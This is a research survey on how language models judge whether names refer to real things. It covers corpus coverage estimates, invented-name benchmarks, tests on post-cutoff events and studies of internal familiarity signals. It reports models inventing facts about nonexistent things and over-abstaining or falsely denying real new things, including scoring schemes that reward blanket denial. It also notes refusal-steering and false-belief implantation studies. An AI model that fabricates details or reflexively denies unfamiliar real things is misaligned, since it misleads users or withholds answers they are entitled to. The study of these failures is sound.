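Much of the writing about a phone appears long after its launch, in repair guides, second-hand listings, comparisons with its rivals and articles about its successor. Training data that ends soon after the launch doesn't include this later writing.

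Suppose a product gets 20 mentions a month, and each one has a 1% chance of being enough for the model to recall the product later. The chance that none of the first month's mentions is enough is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the detection probability is 18%. After twelve months there are 240 mentions, and it is 91%. (This is the search formula again, with the mentions as effort.)

| Months from launch to the end of the data | Mentions | Detection probability | Chance that the product exists given silence, if it was 90% before |
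|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 3 | 60 | 45% | 83% |
| 6 | 120 | 70% | 73% |
| 12 | 240 | 91% | 45% |
| 24 | 480 | 99% | 7% |

If a model knows nothing about a product said to have launched a month before its training cutoff, that is hardly evidence that the product doesn't exist. Even if the launch was supposedly a year before the cutoff, the product is almost as likely to exist as not. The numbers are invented, but any steady rate of mentions gives a curve of this shape.

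Few things are mentioned at a steady rate. A famous phone gets thousands of mentions in its first week, so one month of data may be plenty. A research paper often gets a handful at first and more as other papers cite it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, expect nearly every paper, except those published in roughly the last day, to appear several times in a large dataset, since even an uncited paper is listed on its authors' websites and in several indexes. That is a reasonable guess about coverage, but a model may need far more than several mentions to recall a title.

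The first few mentions of a thing may also contain little information beyond the fact that it exists. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which compared models' knowledge with the content of web pages, found that 20 pages about an entity contained on average 41% of the information in 200 pages. A model trained a month after a product's launch could therefore recognise the product but wrongly deny that it comes in blue.

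Training data can also cover older subjects poorly. A dance hall that closed in 1931 may be as hard for a model to recognise as a phone released last month. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "Forgotten Past" of historical facts that people rarely discuss online. Models do worse on these facts, especially for regions whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

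### How many mentions a model needs

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. It found that accuracy rises with this count and that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

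Such counts are easier to get now, at least for open datasets. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses an index that returns the number of exact copies of a phrase in about thirty milliseconds. The count is a minimum, because a copy with a different quotation mark doesn't match. To check that the index is working, every batch of queries starts with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and the program stops if the count for that phrase is zero.

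To measure how much a model learns from each mention of a fact, researchers insert invented facts into training data a known number of times. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this in 2024 with invented biographies. Their models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store as much as their size allowed, and stored roughly half as much with 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, with many different documents written about each. With no exposures, the models scored near chance on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less than the one before.

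The largest models probably need far fewer exposures. The larger of Gaber and colleagues' two models had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. In the Wikipedia experiment, Calderon and colleagues found that a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, while one with 27 billion failed to store 23%. The strongest models stored nearly all of them, including facts from little-read pages. Those facts may also have appeared in training data more often than the pages' readership suggests, because many sites copy Wikipedia. No published curve shows how many mentions a current frontier model needs, because developers do not release the data needed to draw one.

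The number of times training data mentions a fact is a good but incomplete predictor of whether a model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about particular facts and retrained the models. Adding documents generally helped a model learn a fact but did not guarantee it, and removing them did not always prevent it. How a text refers to something also matters. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, among frequently mentioned facts, those that models answered correctly had a slightly higher share of passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using phrases like "the 47th president". A model may learn less about a phone's name from a hundred forum posts about "the new folding one" than from ten posts that use the name.

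When an existing model is updated with new text, what it learns about something still depends on how often the original training data mentioned it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained several existing models further on new documents and found that how often an entity appeared in the original data best predicted whether a model picked up updated facts about it. The models learned facts about common entities but soon lost them, and they never learned some of the facts about rare entities. A product released between the main training run and a later update is therefore at a disadvantage, because the original data doesn't mention it.

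### Differences between languages and subjects

Seeing a fact in one language does little to help a model recall it in another. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of two languages and varied how often invented facts appeared in each language. For English and Arabic, seeing a fact once in the other language helped 0.9% as much as seeing it once in the language of the question. At that rate, a thousand Arabic articles about a festival would help an English-speaking user about as much as nine English ones. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in the larger model.

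The cause seems to be that the two languages have separate tokens. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, almost nothing it learned from one copy carried over to the other, although the grammar and vocabulary were identical. Languages that share an alphabet share more tokens, so less may be lost between English and Spanish. Frontier models may also transfer more than these small ones. Still, an estimate of d based on English-language products will be too high for a product that only the Arabic press has covered.

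How often a fact appears in a language's training data predicts how well a model recalls it in that language, much as in English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this relationship in every language it studied, from early in training.

Coverage also varies by subject. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on popular, middling and obscure entities. GPT-4 correctly answered 48% of general questions about the most popular entities, but only 16% of questions about the most popular academic ones. Overall accuracy on academic subjects was about 10%. Current models would do far better, but the ranking of subjects is a reason to estimate d separately for papers and films.

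### Estimating what a corpus has missed

Nobody can count the real things missing from a corpus, or body of text, by examining that corpus alone. But if it mentions many things only once or twice, it probably omits many others.

Suppose a researcher draws 100 mentions of village festivals from a corpus, and they name 40 different festivals, 20 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the share of mentions that name something seen only once, here 20/100, to estimate the chance that the next mention will name a festival not among the 40. The reasoning is that if the researcher removed one of the 100 mentions at random, there would be a 20% chance that it named a festival missing from the other 99.

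The statistician Anne Chao later found a minimum for the number of unseen items. If f₁ items appear once and f₂ appear twice, the number that do not appear, f₀, should be at least f₁² / (2f₂). The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a festival gets λ mentions on average in a sample of this size, and mentions are independent. It then has a chance of e^(−λ) of getting none, λe^(−λ) of getting one, and (λ²/2)e^(−λ) of getting two.
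2. Adding each of these up over all festivals gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums, f₁² cannot exceed f₀ × 2f₂.
4. Dividing by 2f₂ gives the minimum for f₀.

For the sample of festivals, the minimum number of missing festivals is 20² / (2 × 10), or 20. There are therefore probably at least 60 festivals, and the sample covers at most about two thirds of them. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is higher, at 80%, because it weights each festival by how often people write about it. The 80% figure is the right one if users ask about festivals in proportion to their fame, but coverage is at most 67% if each festival gets the same number of questions from its own visitors.

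Both estimates fail if the corpus contains copies. If all 100 mentions also appeared on a second website, no festival would appear exactly once, and both methods would estimate that nothing was missing. The researcher should remove copies first, which Cheng and colleagues showed is hard. Neither method accounts for festivals that had no chance of being mentioned, such as one advertised only on a poster, although Chao's figure is still valid as a minimum.

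Kalai and Vempala applied the Good–Turing idea to facts. For example, training data might contain ten statements of people's birthdays, six for Einstein, two for a mayor, and one each for two other people. Two of the ten are about someone mentioned only once, so about 20% of birthday statements in further text of this kind would be about someone new. A model that imitates the text faithfully will produce birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time, and nearly all of these will be wrong because it has no way to work out the dates.

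Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate after pretraining is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. With ten million birthday statements, 20% of them singletons, and 364 wrong dates for each person, the minimum is about 15% minus δ. For ten statements the formula gives a negative number, so the small example only illustrates the idea.

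Collecting more text may not reduce the share of singletons much. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items get most of the mentions, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of an OLMo model and found them uneven, with a few, such as the United States and France, appearing very often and the great majority far less.

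The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match the text. Later training can change that, so such errors are not inevitable in a finished product. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced false statements by deliberately breaking the match, so that the model put more probability on facts it had learned well. A model can also avoid false statements by abstaining.

The theorem also does not predict how often a model will wrongly affirm or deny that something exists. That question has only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the second term is 2, and the minimum falls below zero. The share of singletons is more useful here for estimating missing coverage. It should be calculated separately for each kind of thing and, where dates are available, for each period, because a figure dominated by older festivals will overstate the coverage of last month's festivals. It gives no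 estimate for festivals founded after the cutoff, since the sample cannot contain any text about them.

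## Tests of models on invented, rare and newly released things

Coverage estimates give an upper limit on what a model could know about a kind of thing, but they don't show how it will reply when asked about a name it doesn't know. To find that out, researchers ask about names they have already confirmed to be real or invented. PhantomBench, the source of the Octave of Florian and Airsicol, does this with 62,411 invented names.

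### How PhantomBench builds its names

Jung and Gonen began with 17 collections of real names from medicine, science, law, and events such as festivals, elections and accidents. They made new technical terms in two steps:

1. Cut two real words apart and join the beginning of one to the end of the other. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule".
2. Replace half the words of a real term with blended words or with words from other terms. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

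They invented names for events, works and places by combining a phrase common in real names, such as "Battle for", with a rarer one, such as "Wagner".

Jung and Gonen searched for each of the 109,573 generated names in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns. They removed the 31,001 names they found, which left 78,572 unattested names. They then removed some event names that reused the same phrase too often, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places.

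Two English speakers rated a sample of the names from 1 to 5 for how well formed and how specific they were. The invented terms scored about the same as rare real ones on both, but the invented event names scored only 2.64 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real events. A vague name like "Delta Air train crash" is probably easier to doubt than a real one, so this half of the test may be slightly too easy.

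### Questions that assume the thing exists

Jung and Gonen asked some questions about each name directly, such as "Is X a real term?" In others, they assumed that the thing existed and asked what it means, when it began or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each reply as either an abstention or a hallucination, which here means a false affirmation. Replies counted as abstentions if they doubted the name, denied that it exists, asked for context or suggested a similar name. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

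Six small open models answered questions about every name. Seventeen others, some much larger, answered questions about subsets of roughly 700 to 1,200 names.

| Model and names | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six small models, all names | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all names | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, all names | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
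| Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, events, works and places | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in 2026, accepted only one in sixteen invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained two in five as if they were real when asked what they meant. Gemma 3 12B described the invented "Delta Air train crash" as a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York.

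People usually ask for details, such as how thick a phone is when folded, rather than whether the thing exists, so the higher rates are closer to what users would see. Part of the increase could be reasonable, since a thing is more likely to exist if someone asks for details about it. But that only justifies accepting that the thing may exist, and gives the model no information about details such as where a train crashed. The scoring allows for this difference by counting a reply that accepts the premise but gives no details as abstaining, so a model can do well without denying that anything exists.

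Some of the "meaning" failures are also less serious than they look. "Levamisole dermatitis" is one of the invented terms, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so doctors would understand the phrase if a colleague used it. Under the test's rules, a model that confidently explains the term has hallucinated, even though its explanation may be the natural reading of the words.

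Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, while Llama 3.1 8B explained 26%. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rate fell with size up to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, affirmed 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. SaulLM, a legal model, affirmed 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the model it came from.

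Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 still made false claims about related things. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted the Delta crash but then described a derailment near Atlanta airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

### Invented names and rare real ones

A model that abstains on every name would pass this test, so Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real names. They called a name common if it appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if it appeared no more than 15 times. Across 64 pairs of abstention rates (eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names), abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.78) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31).

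The correlation matters because a model's abstention is evidence that something doesn't exist only to the extent that the model abstains more often on invented things than on real ones. Suppose a model abstains on 85% of invented names, 80% of rare real ones and 10% of common real ones. If a name is equally likely to be invented or rare, abstention lowers the chance that it refers to something real from 50% to 48.5%. If it is equally likely to be invented or common, abstention lowers that chance to about 11%.

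A correlation between models' abstention rates on invented and rare names doesn't prove that the rates are close. If one model abstained on 90% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and another on 60% and 20%, the correlation would be perfect, yet an abstention by either model would still make it more likely that the name was invented. The wording of the replies is more direct evidence. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error, and compared how often each kind occurred. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix and 1 means no overlap, invented and rare names differed by 0.09 for the median model, and invented and common names by 0.43. A user therefore can't learn much from a model's phrasing about whether a name is invented or rare.

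Jung and Gonen see this similarity as useful for research, because invented names can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to collect. The same similarity makes it difficult to decide whether a particular obscure name is real.

The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so their good scores may come partly from abstaining more in general. Jung and Gonen say that web search reduces false affirmations in consumer products because a search for an invented name usually finds nothing. They warn that web search may also increase abstention on real things in languages with less material online.

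### How many unattested names are real

PhantomBench treats absence from Dolma as non-existence. That is a non-existence claim made 62,411 times, and it can be tested.

Jung and Gonen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search and asked it whether 2,260 of the names exist. It flagged 104 of them (4.6%) as existing, or 4.9% after excluding 34 queries that failed and 116 that returned empty replies. They also searched Dolma for other ways of writing each name and found variants of 156 names (6.9%). Of the 42 they inspected, 13 were different things. Removing the doubtful names hardly changed any model's results.

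Their table of rejected names permits a further check, which they did not make. Dolma contained 3,402 of the rejected names exactly once and 1,895 exactly twice. Chao's estimator, which uses such counts to find a minimum for the number of items a sample has missed, gives

3,402² / (2 × 1,895) ≈ 3,050

That is 3.9% of the 78,572 unattested names. The two figures are close, but they measure somewhat different things, and both have weaknesses:

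- A flag is one model's reading of some search results. It may have matched a name to something similar, or missed a page.
- Words can fall next to each other by chance. A headline about a "battle for Wagner" might concern an opera singer, with no battle of that name. Chao's estimator predicts how many more of these strings would turn up in further text, and some of them would name nothing.
- Dolma contains almost nothing from after 2023. A web search can find a name that someone coined in 2025, while Chao's estimator cannot count it.
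- Copied pages in Dolma would make Chao's estimate too low.

Even so, the rule seems to have been right about 95% of the time. That figure depends on where the names came from, so it doesn't mean that any name missing from billions of documents has a 5% chance of being real. Suppose that every name found in Dolma is real and that 3,050 of the others are too. Then about 31% of all the names were real, and Dolma contained 91% of the real ones. Most of the unattested names are invented largely because the method seldom produces a real name. If users had supplied the names and 90% of those were real, an unattested name would have a 45% chance of being real, even with the same coverage. Because Chao's figure is a minimum, the true chance could be higher.

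Absence from a smaller corpus is even weaker evidence that something does not exist. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) counted how often real and invented names appear in the Pile. In the main part of the dataset, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice. In the small part that developers set aside for checking a model, the median real name also appeared at most twice.

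Researchers can be certain that a name is absent if they invent all the documents a model is asked about. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) generates documents about simulated people and companies, then asks about unused names from the same pool. The documents are the only source of facts about this invented world, so any specific answer about an unused name is a fabrication. This method can test how well a model reads the files it has been given, but not whether the model can judge the limits of its own training data.

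### Outdated knowledge and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary details, some rested on a false premise, and some concerned facts that had changed since the models were trained.

The changed facts came from FreshQA, a list of questions about current affairs whose maintainers keep the answers up to date. A model should abstain on any question whose answer changed between the list's versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024. This tests for a mistake related to false denial, in which a model assumes that the world has not changed since its training cutoff. Models that gave more correct answers to the questions whose answers had not changed tended to abstain less on those whose answers had.

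The most discussed result concerns models trained to reason step by step. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models from which they were made. They measured how often each model abstained when a question called for it, averaged over all datasets.

| Model | Correct answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
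| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

The average drop is 24 percentage points. The reasoning text often included doubts that the final answer left out. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy on mathematics and science but either failed to improve its abstention or made it worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but do not abstain on the unsolvable ones.

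These are small reasoning models from early 2025, and the effect may not hold for current ones. In PhantomBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B explained 55% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. The medium figure excludes the fifth of replies that never reached an answer. Reasoning also helps a model recall obscure facts, as the Wikipedia experiment found. It can therefore raise d, which makes a failure to recall more informative, but it can also make the model less likely to say that it recalls nothing. An instruction that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, and Kirichenko and colleagues saw no large increase in needless abstention.

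Models were rarely too cautious on most of the datasets. But in one series of models whose developers published every stage of training, the later stages led to more needless abstention on questions about changing facts.

The judge counted a reply as abstaining if it corrected a mistaken premise, as in "Leopards don't have wings." By that rule, a model that says Apple makes no folding phone has also abstained. The benchmark could therefore give full marks for denying that something real exists, if the thing is too new for the model to know about.

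### Real events from after the cutoff

Tests with new things go back at least to *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which sorted 2,100 entities by the year each first appeared. It hid a few words in sentences about the entities and measured how well models predicted the hidden words. A one-sentence definition helped most with entities newer than the training data. The models of that time only completed text, so nobody asked them whether the entities existed.

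More recent tests give a model a true report of something new and check whether it believes the report. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected true claims about events of 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current events page. All the events took place after the training cutoffs of the seven models they tested. They kept 3,995 claims that the models had wrongly judged false, then gave the models the source Wikipedia cites for each and asked again. In a separate test with older claims, they gave misleading evidence to models that had first judged a claim correctly.

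| Model | True new claims still judged false after correct evidence | Correct verdicts abandoned after misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected three quarters of the true events when shown the evidence. Llama 3 8B accepted nearly all of them, but the last column suggests this was because it accepted most of what it read. Ranking the models by either column alone would be misleading.

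The first column covers only the claims left after Sun and colleagues removed every claim that the models judged correctly, so it is not a general rate of false denial. The models also had to choose between true and false, so some denials may have been guesses that a model would have replaced with "I don't know" if it could. Guessing seems unlikely in most cases for Phi-4, which returned the same wrong verdict in every repeated run for 95% of the claims. Llama 3 8B did so for 38%.

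Lai and Huang (2026) allow models to abstain in *FutureBench*, which uses 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of the six models tested. Without help, the models answered at most 10% correctly. Each model then saw a short news-style passage that supported either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. In one condition, Lai and Huang let the model weigh the passage against its own knowledge. In another, they instructed it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or abstain.

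| Model | Correct with a true passage | Adopted the error in a false passage | Correct with a true passage, told to check | Adopted the error in a false passage, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 71.6% | 56.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 88.8% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.6% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 94.0% |
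| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 92.0% | 78.0% | 91.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed true and false passages equally often, so its acceptance of a passage was no evidence that the passage was true. One would expect this when a model has nothing stored to compare a passage with. For events before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 was correct with 92% of true passages and followed only 43% of false ones.

Telling a model to check did not give it the knowledge it lacked. Claude stopped adopting 247 errors, nearly always by abstaining, but also abstained on 290 questions that it had previously answered correctly from a true passage. With the same instruction, o4-mini adopted more errors and answered fewer questions correctly from true passages. An explicit warning that passages might mislead lowered o4-mini's adoption of errors from 82% to 75% on the later half of the questions, but also lowered its accuracy on true passages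 by 2.5 points.

These passages had no named source, date or second report to confirm them, so they were harder to judge than real search results. The failures on true passages include abstentions and unrelated errors as well as denials. The models are from 2024 and 2025. None of these tests measured how often a current model, asked an ordinary question about a new phone, replies that the phone does not exist.

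### When denying everything scores well

Fact-checking studies differ on whether models judge new claims less accurately. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its cutoff (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on the most recent ones.

Tests could give contradictory results because they contain different shares of false claims. Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that they suspect are false, so a model that calls every unfamiliar claim false can do very well. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system and tests it on recent claims, of which 182 were false and 8 were true. The system labelled about 91% of them correctly, while calling them all false would have scored 96%.

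*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often judge claims published after their cutoffs because the claims concerned earlier events or established policies, or could be checked by combining several older facts. A test of false denial therefore has to use the date when the thing itself first appeared rather than the publication date of an article about it.

Benchmarks of invented names have the most extreme imbalance, since they contain no real names. *HalluLens* (2025) includes a task of this kind and scores it only by the share of invented names that a model accepts as real. A model that answered "That does not exist" to every question would get a perfect score on this task and a hallucination rate of zero on PhantomBench. A model that always answered "I'm not sure" would get the same results, although only the first model would deny that newly released phones exist. Developers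 who select models by such scores have no reason to prefer the second.

### What a test of both errors needs

A fairer test would include four groups of names and report the results for each group separately.

| Names | Suitable reply without web search | Error that the group exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, from before the cutoff | Answer the question | Needless doubt |
| Real but rare, from before the cutoff | Answer if possible, otherwise express doubt | False denial |
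| Real, from after the model's release | Say that it may be too new to know | False denial |
| Invented | Express doubt, and deny only with good reason | False affirmation |

Replies also need three labels, because denial and doubt are different answers. Most of the tests above merge them.

Asking the model for a probability that the thing exists would show more than a label. Suppose a share p of the names in a group is real, the model gives each name the probability q, and the penalty is the squared error. The average penalty is then

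p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and it is smallest when q equals p. If half the names are real, a model that always says 0 has a penalty of 0.5, and one that always says 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. Flat denial no longer pays. But the best value of q still depends on the mix of names in the test. A model tuned on a set with nine invented names for every real one would learn to give each unfamiliar name a 10% chance, which is far too low if most of its users ask about things they have actually seen.

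A single score that combines results for real and invented things can hide which group changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured the gap between the probabilities a model assigned to real and fictional things being real. Training a model on synthetic documents that asserted a single false fact reduced this gap for invented names from 0.94 to 0.62. The probability for real things stayed at about 0.95, so the gap narrowed because the probability for invented things rose. A lower probability for real things could have caused the same drop in the gap, but would need a different remedy.

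The choice of names can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tested real, fictional and made-up names but first dropped those that the original model misjudged. This made sense for its purpose, which was to see whether an intervention changed a model's beliefs. In a test of existence claims, dropping such names would remove the errors that the test is meant to count.

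Things in the newly released group should be later than the model's release, since a stated cutoff is not a firm limit. Even then, a test that leaves the developer's system prompt in place may partly measure what the developer wrote there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions that the system prompt for one Claude model reportedly told it who had won the American presidency, although the inauguration took place after its cutoff.

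Invented names need to be checked again before each use, because a made-up name can become a real one. A test written in the spring of 2026 might well have used "iPhone Duo" as the name of an imaginary folding phone. By October a real phone had that name, and the test would have marked correct answers about it as hallucinations.

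## What happens inside a model when a name is unfamiliar

Jung and Gonen found that models express doubt about invented names and rare real ones in much the same words. Studies of models' internal activity suggest a reason. Models have a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show whether an unfamiliar name is rare, new or invented.

### Finding a signal and testing it

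A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers for each token. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with some property of the text, such as whether it names something real. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Ask the model many questions about real things and average its activations at the last token.
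2. Do the same with matching questions about invented things.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. The result is another list of 2,560 numbers, called a direction.

Researchers test whether the direction affects behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations or subtracting it from them as the model runs. If adding the direction makes the model decline more questions and subtracting it makes the model decline fewer, the direction helps to control refusals.

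A second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate program trained to express the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers look for features that become active on one kind of input, then strengthen or suppress them.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the second method to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

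They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other, across all four kinds of thing. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Changing these features changed the answers. In a test with 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Preventing the model from producing that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, where strengthening the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

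The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Some parts of the model retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attend to it less when the feature is stronger.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in versions of the models that had only learned to continue text, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat versions. So chat training, which teaches a model when to decline, seems to reuse a familiarity signal the model already had.

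The unknown names in the search came from Wikidata, so they belonged to real things that were unfamiliar to the model. One was Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player. The unaltered Gemma model gave his birthplace as Berlin. With moderate steering towards "unknown", it replied that it had no access to such information. With stronger steering, it replied that it couldn't find any information about a player of that name, which a reader could easily take as a hint that he doesn't exist.

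### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it did not recognise. When the model was simply continuing a sentence, it answered "pickleball". As a chat assistant, it declined. The steps seem to be as follows:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them.
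2. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball".
4. Nothing suppresses them for Michael Batkin, so the model declines.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The features the researchers identified are probably only part of the mechanism.

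The model makes errors when it recognises a name but lacks the facts. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name, and they inhibited its refusal to answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

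A model can recognize a name while knowing little about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. It measured how well a model's internal activity separated two groups of names by the probability that a random name from one group scores higher than a random name from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Famous and invented names separated at 0.95 or better in every model. Yet the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19.

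The models hardly ever acted on the signal, declining twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. A model apparently has to learn to refuse when a name is unfamiliar. Gemma-4-12B has learned this, and a second study, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steered it along a familiarity direction. Lowering familiarity raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and raising it cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

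It is hard to predict from this how a model would handle "iPhone Duo". The familiar word "iPhone" might suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's name did, and the model would then invent a thickness. Or the whole name might register as unknown, like "20 Angry Men", and the model would decline to answer.

### Whether refusals share a direction

Models also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons, using pairs of questions that differ in as little as possible:

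| Reason to abstain | Model should abstain | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Safety | How to pick the lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

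The researchers computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. In the middle layers, adding a direction generally increased abstention and subtracting it reduced abstention, while random directions had no clear effect. For example, the unaltered model replied that the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, were not a recognised team. With the knowledge direction subtracted, it gave a date for the team's last no-hitter.

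The three directions overlap a little. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.190 for knowledge and safety, 0.163 for knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.092 for ambiguity and safety. Similarities for random directions were typically within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real, but the knowledge and safety directions have less than 4% in common (0.190 squared).

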